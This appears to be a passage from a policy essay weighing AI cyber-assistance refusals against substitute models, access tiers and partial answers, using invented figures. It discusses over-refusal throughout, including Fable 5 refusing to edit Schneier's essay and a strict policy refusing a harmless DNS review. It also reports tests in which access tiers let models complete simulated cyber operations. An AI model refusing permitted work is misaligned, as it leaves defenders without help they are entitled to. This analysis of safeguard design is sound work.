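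Very severe harm can justify refusals even when almost every user is honest. If one request in 100,000 is malicious and H is a million, the result is almost the same as in the original example. A provider might therefore reasonably refuse some questions about dangerous pathogens, even if biologists ask nearly all of them. But nobody can measure such a small share or such a large harm with any confidence, and a provider could justify almost any refusal by assuming a big enough catastrophe.

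Urgency mostly affects professionals. During a break-in, an answer is worth more to them, they have less time to find a substitute, and delay can hurt customers. If B were 20, p were 0.5 and c were 5, professionals would lose 14,850 units from being refused, more than the 10,000 units of harm that refusing could prevent even if attackers found no help anywhere. Attackers usually choose when to strike, so they can find a suitable model beforehand, while defenders have to prepare without knowing the date.

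Cisco Talos calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty" and says that each refusal sends the analyst back to working by hand. But Hugging Face, its main example, used another model instead. A team with a substitute ready still loses time, but much less.

Both recovery rates also depend on the capability gap between the model that refuses and the substitute. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports tests by Vals AI on simulated corporate networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the hacking tasks on average, compared with 81% for OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use. An attacker without access to the OpenAI model could therefore use DeepSeek's to complete about 90% as many tasks. If that figure carried over to real attacks, it would be above the break-even point in the invented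 example.

Price narrows the gap further. An attack with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3 in the tests, while one with GPT-6 Sol cost $17 to $46. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model at least five times for the price of one GPT-6 Sol attack and keep the best result, although extra attempts don't help with a task that the cheaper model can never do.

In the joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 got only about 60% as far as the best American systems, which suggests a lower recovery rate. A capability gap like this can hold back attackers more than defenders, because an incomplete attack may achieve nothing, while an explanation of 60% of a log is still useful to a defender. This advantage disappears in exploit work, where half an exploit may be of little use to defenders either. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told InternetUA that researchers can hardly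 confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

### The policy arguments

CNA quotes Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, who argues that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage. He says the gap between defenders and attackers will widen as unrestricted open models improve. The best reply is that defenders can use those models too, so refusals favour attackers in this way only if attackers regain more of the refused help than defenders do. That is plausible where a company has to approve a model, check it for tampering and buy hardware before anyone can use it, since a criminal can skip all three steps. A company that has already done this work has removed much of the disadvantage, so Olejnik's argument is strongest for hospitals, councils and small firms that can't afford to do it in advance.

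Some restrictions would make the disadvantage worse. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused. In the invented example, cutting the professionals' recovery rate from 80% to 20% raises the loss from refusing them from 1,980 units to 4,950. Criminals would ignore the ban, so their recovery rate would hardly change. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but wants policymakers to test models on the work of practising defenders before deciding what to restrict.

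Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, told CNA that AI companies should move from a single refusal policy for everyone to "controlled capability allocation". His approach would keep the safeguards but change who can get past them.

Verified access would make refusals less of a burden for professionals without giving anonymous attackers more help. However, it can't stop attackers from using open models, and it helps only the professionals whom a provider approves. InternetUA reports that even verified users may get a full answer one day, and a shortened one or a refusal to the same request on another.

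Security expert Bruce Schneier thinks attempts to control AI models are futile. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security), he argues that most controls apply in only one country and don't cover models on private machines, and that American companies are at most a few months ahead. He wants defenders to have the best AI available and the US government to make clear that it won't ban models with advanced cyber abilities. He adds that Fable 5 wouldn't edit his essay and switched to a weaker model instead.

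Refusals would be futile only if attackers could recover nearly everything they were refused. Schneier's best evidence that they can is that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's vulnerability findings with a smaller model and more sophisticated software around it. But many attackers lack the skill to build that software. Open models can also have guardrails, contrary to what Schneier writes, although users can remove them. Controls that hold back unskilled attackers for a few months may still prevent a lot of harm.

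WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a vendor's blog post, uses the attack on Hugging Face to argue that blanket refusals do little to stop determined attackers but reliably obstruct defenders. However, we can't tell from the attack whether refusals would have stopped it, because OpenAI had reduced them for its test.

Uren also wants governments to focus on defence, and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He concedes that attackers can't yet ask an open model to run a whole campaign by itself, but says that open models already speed up expert hackers and that ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models. The Addis Ababa case is weak support for this, because that hacker never had to switch away from hosted models. Uren says the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine, but he doesn't cite a test.

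Uren's column also describes a police operation that disrupted the Bumblebee malware service in May 2024. The service was back by October, but Uren still considers such operations worthwhile because criminals have to spend time and effort rebuilding and come to trust each other less. Refusals might also help by causing delay. Suppose that refused attackers eventually get all the help they wanted, but a third of their targets have fixed the flaw by then. The attackers' effective recovery rate is then about 67%, and refusing gains about 1,350 units in the invented example. A refusal probably causes a much shorter delay than a police operation, though, because downloading a model can take hours while rebuilding a criminal network can take months.

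AI companies also defend restrictions as a way to gain time. Before it released Fable 5, Anthropic withheld its Mythos models from the public because it lacked safeguards that could prevent serious misuse, according to CyberScoop. It didn't expect withholding them to keep powerful cyber abilities scarce for long. IDM quotes the company as saying that cheap models with these abilities "are around the corner" and that it wanted institutions to prepare.

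Selected defenders did use the time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says its models helped Poland's CERT Polska find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes prevented attacks it had observed.

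The best reply to the companies is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. CyberScoop cites a warning from three security organisations that attackers with AI may find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Organisations outside the restricted programmes also have to wait without the tools. They benefit indirectly when participants fix software that everyone uses, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in Claude credits for open-source work. But those fixes don't remove the flaws in the outside organisations' own code.

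### Scoring the request

To refuse fewer harmless requests, a provider needs to estimate the harm and benefit of each answer. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposes five scores that ignore what users say about their purpose. The researchers found that three leading models refused a request to collect files likely to contain passwords and then erase the logs when it had one introduction, but complied when it had another. The framework would give both versions the same scores.

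The last column of the table shows the paper's scores for a harmless request. The user wants a review of a company's DNS settings, which direct web and email traffic to the right computers, and suggestions for making them more secure.

| Dimension | What it measures | Scale | DNS review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None to full automation | None or almost none |
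| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant to attack | Negligible to catastrophic | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would show | Non-expert to expert | Practitioner, with about 3–10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such requests | Extremely rare to extremely common | Quite uncommon |

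The paper applies three sample policies to these scores. Two allow the DNS review, but the strictest, which accepts only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, refuses it. The experts may have rated the risk as medium because bad DNS settings can cut off a company's website and email. But the review would contribute almost nothing to an attack, so H is close to zero and refusing has only downsides. The strict policy over-refuses because it accounts for how bad an attack could be but not for whether the answer would help with one. The researchers describe it as overly restrictive and don't recommend it.

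Most of the dimensions correspond to terms in the formula. Contribution, risk and complexity help estimate H, defensive benefit corresponds to B, and a request that honest users rarely make may have a higher m. The framework has no score for either recovery rate. It accounts for how much expertise an attacker would need without AI, but not for whether another model would answer. Two requests could therefore get identical scores even if an open model could handle only one.

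Anthropic's rule for vulnerability searches on Fable 5 took into account what other models could find. A provider that does this has to update its policy whenever a better open model comes out. Each company might also use its competitors' laxity to justify its own. If every provider answers whatever another provider already answers, the least careful one sets the standard.

The framework can't yet run by itself because experts scored the requests by hand, sometimes disagreeing, and the paper includes no automatic scoring method. Scoring each request separately also misses attacks split into harmless-looking steps. The paper includes sample decisions but no trial with real users, so it can't show how many over-refusals the framework would prevent.

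### Partial answers and vetted access

The paper also suggests partial answers and wider access for verified users. Both change the terms of the formula.

Suppose a partial answer gives professionals 80% of the benefit, so they don't switch, and gives attackers 20% of the harmful help, so they look for the rest elsewhere. Or suppose the provider gives half of the professionals full answers through vetted access and refuses everyone else. The table uses the same invented figures as before and leaves out the burden of applying for access.

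| Policy | Net value if attackers recover 20% elsewhere | Net value if attackers recover 90% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 6,020 | −980 |
| Give everyone a partial answer | 5,410 | −190 |
| Approve half of the professionals | 7,010 | 10 |
| Approve half of the professionals and, by mistake, one attacker in ten | 6,210 | −90 |

In this example, partial answers are better than refusals only when attackers have good alternatives. The harmful help that gets through then adds little to what attackers could find anyway, and professionals don't have to switch models. When attackers have few alternatives, the harm from the same help outweighs the benefit to professionals.

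A partial answer also has to separate what defenders need from what attackers need. That may be possible for a suspicious log, where a model could explain what a command did without supplying reusable code. It is much harder when a penetration tester needs a working exploit. The experiment on partial answers suggests that professionals may also fail to notice that something is missing. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that even a full refusal can signal a flaw.

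Vetted access removes professionals from the group that the provider refuses. If half of them leave that group, the malicious share of the remaining requests rises from 1% to about 2%, so each refusal is more likely to stop an attacker.

A test by Anthropic shows how much a user's level of access can affect refusals. Help Net Security reports that the company ran Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each, with the safeguards for different levels of access. Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access isn't meant for offensive work, so the 46 blocks don't show that it fails incident responders. But a penetration tester who could get only that level would have a strong reason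 to use another model.

An attacker who obtained Red Team Access by deception would get the same help as an honest tester, though Anthropic's data retention gives it some chance of noticing such an attacker. OpenAI also varies access by level. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reports that the higher of Daybreak's two tiers offers a more advanced model. A mistaken approval for that tier could therefore do more harm.

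Applying for access is also a burden. If that burden came to 2 units per request from an approved professional, it would cancel the entire gain from vetting in the invented example. A penetration-testing firm can spread the burden of one application across thousands of requests, but a small company with a single break-in to investigate can't and may find it quicker to use an open model.
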